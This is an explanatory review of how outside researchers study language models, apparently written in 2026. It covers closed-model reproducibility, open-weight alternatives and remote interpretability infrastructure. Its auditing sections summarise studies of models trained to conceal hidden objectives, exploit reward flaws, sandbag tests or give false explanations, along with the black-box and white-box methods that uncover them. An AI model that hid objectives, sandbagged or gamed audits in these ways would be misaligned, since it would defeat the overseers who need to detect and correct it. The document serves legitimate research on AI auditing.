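| Doesn't say how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reports nothing about use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doesn't say who is liable | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Doesn't establish a direct path from award to use | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

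Hidden conditions, such as a contract that only a university could sign, were rarer than Lavinda had expected. Each pass found just three across all ten programmes. The programmes were much vaguer about what happens after an award. The restriction on institutions matters most for an unaffiliated researcher, because it rules out half the programmes before any question of approval.

The last row is the most striking but also among the least reliable. Lavinda measured agreement between the passes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

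$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The passes agreed on the path from award to use for five programmes out of ten, and chance alone would produce about 31% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or about 0.28, which is low.

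Most of the eight or nine programmes in that row were also only possible or unclear problems. The first pass confirmed one, Anthropic's Claude Team plan for scientists, and the second confirmed none. Both passes found that nine programmes state who can apply, but one counted 54 separate conditions and the other 37. The results on institution type and duration are more dependable because the passes agreed perfectly on them. Even there, both passes rely on AI models and could make the same mistake, and Lavinda didn't have a second researcher code the documents independently.

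Lavinda also followed one award at an unnamed American university, where Lavinda was the principal investigator. A provider had granted the group a 25-seat workspace. The university required staff to contact its IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted scientific information, and what approval this would need. The system automatically created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had sent a decision, a request for documents or the name of someone who could decide. Lavinda reports still having no answer when the paper appeared.

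This is one request at one university, described by the person who made it. The screenshots don't show when Lavinda sent it, so the only evidence for the 18 days is the author's account. Eighteen days is also not very long for a university to review a new supplier, and the IT department may have been working on the request without saying so. The case shows that a researcher can follow the published rules and still be left waiting, but not how often this happens.

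Lavinda suggests that programmes should record how many recipients start using their awards, how long this takes and whether they are still using them after about 90 days. Until they do, an academic applicant would be wise to ask the IT department about approval before applying, because OpenAI's credits expire after a year even if the university hasn't answered.

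## What can be learned about a closed model without its internals?

A researcher with API credits can send a closed model thousands of prompts and analyse the replies, but these often can't support scientific claims about the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: the provider can change or withdraw the model behind a name, other parts of the product can affect the replies, and the provider doesn't supply some quantities researchers need.

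### Changed and retired models

A finding about a model is only useful later if the model's name still refers to the same system. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI no longer offers either of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

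A researcher can avoid an unnoticed switch to a newer default model by requesting a dated version, for as long as the provider offers it. OpenAI, for example, has offered three dated versions of GPT-4o. Some chat products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people can get different behaviour from the same product on the same day.

Anthropic offers access to certain retired models, which makes some replications possible, but only for those models. Michaelov and colleagues would like providers to let users fix an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give credible assurances that they are doing so. They know of no provider that does all this. In the meantime, they advise researchers to report the model version and date of each experiment, so that readers at least know when not to expect the same result.

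Retiring a closed model also affects studies of open-weight models. Heidari and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade other models' replies, and once OpenAI withdraws it, nobody will be able to grade new replies in exactly the same way. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing every reply with its grade, so that others can grade the same replies with a new model and compare the results.

### The product around the model

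A chat product may put hidden instructions before the user's message, search the web, run a calculator or filter the reply. Michaelov and colleagues mention a system that did better at arithmetic with a calculator than its language model did alone. When a closed product gets a sum right, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the network did the arithmetic or a tool did. This matters for interpretability because, if a tool did it, the network contains no arithmetic mechanism to find.

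Hidden instructions also distort comparisons. Language models are very sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so two products built on similar models can behave differently because their instructions differ. Anthropic is one of the few companies that publish any part of these instructions. Using an API may avoid some of the layers that a chat app adds, but providers generally don't disclose how they process requests or exactly how they sample tokens.

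Companies can give each other more direct access to their models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tests ran with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. This brought the results closer to the models' own behaviour, but it depended on an agreement between the two developers.

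### Missing probabilities

Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher wants to know whether a model takes account of what is physically possible. The model's top guess, which might be "clothes", reveals little. Michaelov and colleagues recommend comparing "leaves", which would be unusual but would work, with "water", which wouldn't:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{leaves} \mid c) - \log p(\text{water} \mid c)$$

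Here $c$ is the text so far, and a positive $\Delta$ means the model gives *leaves* the higher probability. The researcher chooses both words and needs their probabilities even if the model never writes either one. The original GPT-3 provided such probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that does.

A researcher could estimate the probabilities by asking for the next word many times, but this is expensive for unlikely words. If the model gives "water" a probability of one in a million, it will write the word about once in a million replies. With a 30-token prompt, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a million replies would cost about $140, and a single occurrence is too few for a good estimate. A test with a thousand such sentences would cost about $140,000.

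Researchers can easily ask a model which word fits better, but this changes the task to answering a question about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often both, so the method could make them look better than they are. Asking a model how confident it is has a similar flaw, because the percentage it writes may not match the probability it assigned to its answer.

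As a partial substitute, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) has an open model read what a closed agent did and uses the open model's probabilities to measure how trustworthy the action is. A one-token verdict reached an AUROC of 0.67 on database queries, 0.71 on tool calls and 0.78 on programming tasks, which is good enough to flag actions for a second look. But these probabilities reflect the open model's assessment of the action, so they can't replace the closed model's own probabilities in the pillow test.

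### Which research goals can a closed model serve?

Michaelov and colleagues reach a different verdict for each kind of research:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Producing solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is fixed | Yes |
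| Comparing models | Only in principle, if the version is fixed and the model can be separated from the product | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from internals | No | Sometimes, because some questions also need training data or code |

One recorded success is enough to show that a system can do something, and later changes to the product don't invalidate that evidence. A mathematical proof produced by the model also remains valid after such changes, and readers can check it without knowing how the model found it.

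"Only in principle" is a strict verdict on ordinary testing. A result that holds for one version over a few weeks can still be valuable to the people using that version. Michaelov and colleagues accept this for research on how products affect people, which should study the version the public uses even though its makers keep changing it. They don't accept it for claims about language models in general. They answer the objection that open-weight models take more money and expertise to run by saying it isn't clear what anyone learns from a cheaper experiment with unreliable conclusions.

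### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Studying a model's internal mechanism requires access to its internals, but it is less obvious whether that access helps answer questions about behaviour, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. Researchers test whether it helps by running auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then see who can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model then investigated it without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

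The game shows that auditors can uncover a model's hidden objective. It is a weak test of what access to internals adds, because only four teams took part and only one failed. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the team that failed was the one with the least access. Differences between the people on each team could also explain the results. The game didn't include harmless models designed to mislead the teams, so it couldn't measure how likely they were to accuse a harmless model.

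Human teams can't audit the same model again once they know what was planted in it, so researchers have started to use automated auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It worked by talking to the models, as an outsider with API access could.

### Which auditing tools work best?

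*AuditBench*, which came partly out of the Anthropic and MATS fellowships, compares tools on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They trained half the models on sample conversations showing the behaviour and half on invented documents describing it. They then gave each model either milder or tougher training to stop it from disclosing the behaviour.

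The auditor was always Claude Haiku 4.5. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box methods:

| Tool | What the model does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Answers the auditor's messages | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | Continues a reply that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
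| User sampling | Writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Text completion | Continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model helped the auditor by generating a wide range of prompts.

The five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and steering, helped with only some models. Among models with the milder training against confession, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned from documents, but success stayed at about a third on those that had learned from conversations. On models with the tougher training, the tools lowered the auditor's average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

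Extra information can mislead an auditor or go unused. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on those faults. In another case, a sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming in a model that cheats on coding tests. Despite this strong clue, the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

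The averages also obscure some successes. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one model in this group, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Prefilling with varied prompts worked about as well, succeeding in 15 attempts.

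These results are less encouraging than they look for someone studying a closed model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that some of their black-box methods need access that ordinary APIs don't normally offer, such as having the model complete the user's message. If a provider accepts only complete chat messages, the auditor can't use any of the three best tools in *AuditBench* and is left with ordinary chat.

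Cywiński and colleagues found a similar ranking with models that used secret knowledge but denied having it. One model gave hints about a word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. In most settings, the auditor succeeded more often when it was shown information from the models' activations. Prefilling and user sampling worked even better, revealing the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time.

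An earlier draft of Cywiński and colleagues' paper reported much better results for white-box methods on the model with the secret word. They traced this to the training data, which contained little besides the secret, so the model's activations were too strongly skewed towards it. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation. Planted behaviours can therefore make white-box tools look better than they are, depending on how researchers plant them.

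### What if the model explains itself?

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's internals add anything to the model's own explanations of its decisions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the copies were trained to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third were not trained to explain it.

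The auditor saw ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, and had to work out the rule. Let $D$ be the decisions it saw, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new case $X$. Zhong and colleagues prove that adding $W$ can raise the best achievable accuracy by no more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much information the tool's output gives the auditor about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation reveals the full rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If the tool adds 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), it could raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

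The auditor's accuracy on new cases fits this account:

| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | No training in explaining | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
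| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Asking the model directly worked best when its answers were truthful. When they weren't, relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input matters, gave the largest gain. Circuit tracing, using the circuit-tracer library, gave no reliable benefit.

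Zhong and colleagues also found that gradient methods mostly picked out the facts that affected the decision. The other readouts they analysed carried almost no information about which facts mattered, and several mainly reflected each fact's identity. Access to internals therefore helps only if the method picks out the relevant part of the computation.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), a separate study of planted biases, similarly found that black-box auditors did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. This is a problem for auditors of closed models, who don't know in advance whether a model's explanations are honest.

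### Behaviour that nobody planted

The experiments so far used models with artificial habits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes and oddities that arise naturally. In one case, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum`. In 26 of 30 replies, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in only one reply after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, so the familiar names had evidently caused it.

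An outsider could run this experiment on a closed model because it needs no internals. Karvonen and colleagues automated it with a language model that detects odd behaviour and then tests 5 to 15 changes to the prompt. Each investigation costs $1 to $2 in API calls, so $1,000 in credits would pay for several hundred, or fewer if the model under study is expensive to run.

They then tested whether white-box tools help predict the results of such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would alter the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (which describe activations in words) did not improve its predictions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them.

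The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included that causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that worked. Planted habits are easier to detect because narrow training often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually in the prompt, where anyone can read it.

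Some researchers defend these tools as a source of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They found that Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone.

The test has two important limits. It excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment being predicted. The test's findings therefore don't apply to these methods, which interpretability researchers use to establish cause and effect. The test also covered only behaviours whose causes could be revealed by changing the prompt. Interpretability tools may be more useful where no such change exists, for instance in finding out whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested influenced its reply. Anthropic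 used them on questions of this kind in its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, but outsiders can't repeat that work.

Researchers also cannot make up for the lack of internals by asking the model to predict its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to do this. Each model got better at predicting itself, but learned to predict the other just as well from the same data. Their experiments gave no sign that a model's predictions draw on information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks.

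### Separating internals from skill, time and training data

An audit with internals may succeed partly because the auditors were more skilled, had more time or had seen the training data. *AuditBench* gives the clearest evidence about skill, because it used the same model as the auditor throughout. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion barely helped when the auditor had to think of its own prompts, leaving success at about 35%. The auditor didn't try text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

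When a second model supplied the prompts, text completion reached 86.6% on the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. White-box tools averaged 46.9% on the same models, so using a black-box tool well helped far more than having access to activations. Better white-box tools might narrow the gap, since Sheshadri and colleagues say the tools' raw outputs were too long and noisy for the auditor to use without several rounds of filtering.

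*Pando* shows that observing more of a model's decisions can partly replace access to its internals. When the auditor saw only three decisions, relevance patching raised its accuracy by about ten percentage points on models that gave false explanations or had not been trained to give explanations. The advantage shrank as the auditor saw more decisions. Internals are therefore most valuable to someone who can make only a few queries.

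In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute gave an auditing team of three or four people 160 person-hours to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Another team had prepared the models, three of which were harmless but had odd habits. The auditors prompted the models, read transcripts and used probes. They classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging, mainly because the odd habits looked suspicious.

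The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Because they got the time and access together, the result alone can't separate the effects of each. But Taylor and colleagues can trace the improvement to training, because training on a single correct answer sharply raised the score of a sandbagging model that the team had missed. The same method restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it also improved some of the harmless ones, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

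This kind of training doesn't require reading activations, so an outsider could in principle try it through the API if a company offers fine-tuning for a closed model. The game involved only one auditing team and models based on Llama 3.3 70B, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

The auditors in *AuditBench*, *Pando* and the AI Security Institute's game didn't have the training data, so their results can't be due to it. But these experiments also can't show how much the data would have helped. Half the models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, so an auditor with those documents could have read the answer in them. If any team in the game by Marks and colleagues had both the weights and the training data, its success would be weak evidence for the value of internals.

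### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but finding none doesn't rule failures out, because there are more possible prompts than anyone could try. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

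With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can get some of this benefit without a company's help by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Auditors who can fine-tune a model can also check whether harmful abilities remain after safety training.

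Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, as an example of what interpretability could add. Testing a model with conservative and liberal users can reveal political flattery, but it can't rule it out. They suggest checking whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. This result would probably be rare, though, because a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact, whether or not it then flatters the user.

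Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Audits of public training sets have found hateful and abusive material that earlier checks missed. Knowing what the developer has already tested helps an auditor look for problems elsewhere.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for behavioural audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because evidence about a system has to come from the system itself. Black-box tests show what the model does in practice, work on any design, and carry less risk for the developer than stronger access. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as necessary, not always sufficient, and leaves open when an audit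 needs more.

The later experiments support some parts of Casper and colleagues' argument better than others. Taylor and colleagues got their best results by training the models, and gradients gave a modest but consistent gain in *Pando*. Sparse autoencoders, which Casper and colleagues called a promising recent advance, have mostly disappointed as auditing tools. Perhaps the strongest part of the case for access is the claim that gradient-based attacks find failures that good prompting misses, but none of the experiments tested it.

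In all of these experiments, success meant that an auditor could identify or predict behaviour. Interpretability researchers often want to know how a model produces its behaviour, and two models can give identical answers by different means. For example, prompts with unfamiliar numbers can show whether a closed model has merely memorised its sums, but not which of two methods of addition it uses if both always give the same result.

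## How well do open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Independent researchers who want to know how a model adds numbers, not just whether it adds them correctly, mostly have to study open-weight models. By late 2026 they could download models with more than a trillion weights that scored about as well as closed models released a few months earlier. It is harder to tell whether a mechanism in one of these models also exists in Claude or GPT.

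### What can a researcher download?

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model built in-house, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion weights, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). The French company Mistral had released a model with about a trillion weights in October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a comparison of models on security analysis, includes a Qwen model whose name suggests it has 2.4 trillion weights. The sizes of the other models below come from *Available Models*, NRP's list of the language models on an academic computing platform.

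| Model | Developer | Weights | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 2 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | About 1 trillion | 2 TB |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 1.5 TB |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 120 billion | 240 GB |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | 64 GB |
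| Gemma | Google DeepMind | 31 billion | 62 GB |

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts. It uses 55 billion weights per token, so it needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model of that size. But the next token may go to other experts, so all 1.1 trillion weights have to stay in memory. At 16 bits, that takes four machines with eight H100s each. Renting them at $3.99 per GPU-hour would use up $15,000 in less than five days. This design also complicates experiments, because changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use.

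Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, which doesn't affect someone who only wants to study the model. Developers can't take back open weights after release (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*), so a researcher who keeps a copy can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, which is often impossible with a closed one.

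### How far behind are they?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between any two models is less certain than the average gap.

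In late November, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still listed this as the newest general estimate, alongside later ones for particular skills. Other estimates come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), UK AI Security Institute tests reported in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), and a report by the model-hosting site Hugging Face, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

| Who estimated it, and when | What they compared | Lag |
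|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
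| Hugging Face, autumn 2026 | Open and proprietary models in general | 2 to 5 months |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. The post also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) puts the usual rule of thumb at six months to a year and finds open models less useful for physicists' work.

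The scoring method can change which group is ahead. On one stage of the test in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, the median open-weight model led by 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's original scoring, but trailed by 0.63 to 0.70 under the paper's revised scoring. The best open and the best closed model differed by at most 0.04 on the revised metrics.

Comparisons also tend to set an open model against a closed product. Mozilla notes that one popular index scores two leading closed models as deployed systems, including their fallbacks. Michaelov and colleagues therefore don't consider a higher reported score enough reason to choose a closed model for research.

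For interpretability, whether two models work in similar ways matters more than whether they score similarly. Models with similar scores don't always even behave similarly. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. Four of its five open-weight models formed a cautious group, with serious failures in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, compared with about 21% for the bolder closed models. However, the three pairs that agreed most closely involve only three models. Two are from Z.ai, and Epoch AI lists the third, Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API. The grouping may therefore reflect a few developers' choices more than openness.

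### What do most releases leave out?

The four-month estimate describes the best open model at any given time, but a researcher who wants ready-made features has to use a smaller and usually older one. Google DeepMind's suites cover models with up to 27 billion weights and Alibaba's cover models with up to 35 billion. Ergo is more than thirty times larger than the largest of these. The auditing experiments used a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B, which is somewhat larger than the models in those suites but still has far fewer than a trillion weights.

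A fellow could probably train an autoencoder for one layer of Ergo. In theory, passing 8 billion tokens through the model would take about 600 H100-hours, or about $2,400, because each token uses few of the model's weights. In practice it would cost more, because the work has to run on 32 processors at once and they would rarely all be busy. Training a full suite of autoencoders would require a company's budget or several groups sharing the work.

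Nobody outside the developer can make up for missing training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Tse and colleagues likewise say that most frontier models labeled "open source" are only open-weight. Research on where a feature comes from needs both training data and checkpoints, so most releases can't support it.

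Two families of models do come with both. Pythia, from EleutherAI, is a set of small English-language models that were all trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. For four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, researchers can download nine versions that differ in random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. If a mechanism appears in all nine, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But these models are too small, and have had too little further training, to do many of the things that interest safety researchers, such as recognising when they are being tested.

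OLMo is large enough for some of those questions, including when a model begins to detect changes to its activations, which Anthropic's fellows asked. Its 32-billion-weight version is still about a thirtieth the size of Ergo. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code. For now, researchers mostly have to choose between a strong model and a well-documented one.

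### Running an experiment on a shared model

Researchers who can't afford to host a large model can send their experiments to a server that already has one in memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) offers this for free. Northeastern University developed it with the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, using money from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, a free Python library.

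Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate it with three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that can make the model say the opposite of what it otherwise would. Given the prompt "The truth is the", for example, the model produces "lie" in place of "truth" when the researcher activates all three. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher opens the model in NNsight, which downloads a description of its layers but not its 16 GB of weights.
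2. Inside a block of code that NNsight calls a tracing context, the researcher selects the MLP in layer 16, sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token, and asks to save the model's output. Nothing runs yet.
3. NNsight turns these instructions into an intervention graph, a list of operations with links showing which ones depend on which. Some links read values from the model, and others write changed values back.
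4. When the researcher leaves the block, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
5. The server runs the prompt through its preloaded copy of the model. At layer 16 it makes the change, and the later layers continue from the changed values.
6. The server sends back the saved output and discards everything else.

The graph can't contain loops, so a researcher can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20, but not the reverse in the same run. Before sending anything, NNsight can check the graph with dummy data for errors such as mismatched dimensions.

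The same system can return gradients, train a probe on the server or fine-tune a small add-on to the model. This gives NDIF's users most of what they could do with their own copy, including attribution methods that need a backward pass. Users never change the original weights, so one person's changes don't affect anyone else's results. Anthropic's in-house system, Garçon, has a similar purpose. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon runs whatever code the researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety.

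Sending back only the saved values matters because activations are large. At 60 MB per second, the speed in one of the paper's tests, downloading every layer's activations for a single 1,000-token prompt would take more than four seconds. A patching experiment usually needs only a single number, such as the difference between two words' scores, which the server can calculate. An older service, Petals, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. In a direct comparison, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching.

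### How fast is it, and who can use it?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how long it took to load a model and then patch a batch of 32 sentences, on their own cluster and through NDIF:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading, own cluster | 6.0 s | 43.6 s |
| Loading, NDIF | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| Patching, own cluster | 0.33 s | 1.99 s |
| Patching, NDIF | 1.00 s | 2.37 s |

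NDIF saves time at the start because the model is already in memory, and then loses a little on every batch because data has to travel over the network. If $L$ is loading time and $P$ is patching time, a researcher's own cluster catches up after

$$n = \frac{L_{\text{own}} - L_{\text{NDIF}}}{P_{\text{NDIF}} - P_{\text{own}}}$$

batches. That is about 8 batches for the 8-billion-weight model and 114 for the 70-billion one. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that remote running becomes faster for models with 3 billion weights or more. In their detailed figures for Meta's OPT models, though, the patching itself took longer through NDIF at every size from 125 million to 66 billion weights, so the time saved must come from loading. The main benefit of NDIF is that a researcher doesn't need the processors at all.

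Researchers who share a GPU also have to wait for one another. In a test with up to 100 simulated users on one GPU, the typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled one request at a time. The developers planned to combine several users' requests into one run, which should shorten the wait.

The service suits probing, patching and steering better than training large sets of autoencoders. Downloading one layer's activations for 8 billion tokens from a model of width 4,096 would take nearly two weeks at 60 MB per second. Training on the server would avoid the download but would occupy a model that other people want to use.

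In April 2026, NDIF's front page showed four models: Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator. NDIF's *Get Started* also mentions other sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Researchers can deploy further models on demand, including training checkpoints, which would help with the kind of work that Pythia and OLMo allow.

These models are well behind the best open ones. Even the full DeepSeek-R1, in its May 2025 update, scored only 142.2 on Epoch AI's index. That is level with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and 17 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Researchers who relied on the named models in April 2026 were therefore more than a year behind the best closed models, unless an on-demand model let them catch up.

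The other limit is eligibility, because NDIF's *The Fabric* reserves the publicly funded computers for people in education and research with an American affiliation or collaborator. But *Get Started* describes all the hosted models as open for public use, so it isn't clear how strictly NDIF applies the rule. Anyone in the world can use the NNsight library on their own hardware. People who don't write code can run experiments through a web app called Workbench, but NDIF hosts no closed models.

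### When will another model have the same mechanism?

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what a circuit traced in one model, such as Llama, reveals about any other model. Psychologists face a similar problem when they generalize from a few hundred people to all humans, but they can at least say which population they sampled from. Interpretability researchers usually pick a convenient model, and nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

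Trott describes each model by three things: its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. The more of these two models share, the better the grounds for expecting the same mechanism in both. It also has to be clear what "the same" means, since the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, and a head that does some job in one model may have a different number in another. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

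| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some part of each does the same job |
| Developmental | The part appears after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It works with the same kinds of other parts |
| Configurational | It forms a similar geometric pattern in the weights or activations |

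Induction heads do well on the first four. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Port Stanley" and then reaches "Port" again, the head makes "Stanley" more likely. Researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes. They emerge at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they depend on another head that tracks the previous token. Trott argues that they recur because copying earlier patterns directly helps a model predict the next token, which every language model learns to do. A mechanism that researchers define in terms of a human concept may not help with prediction so directly, so it may not recur across models.

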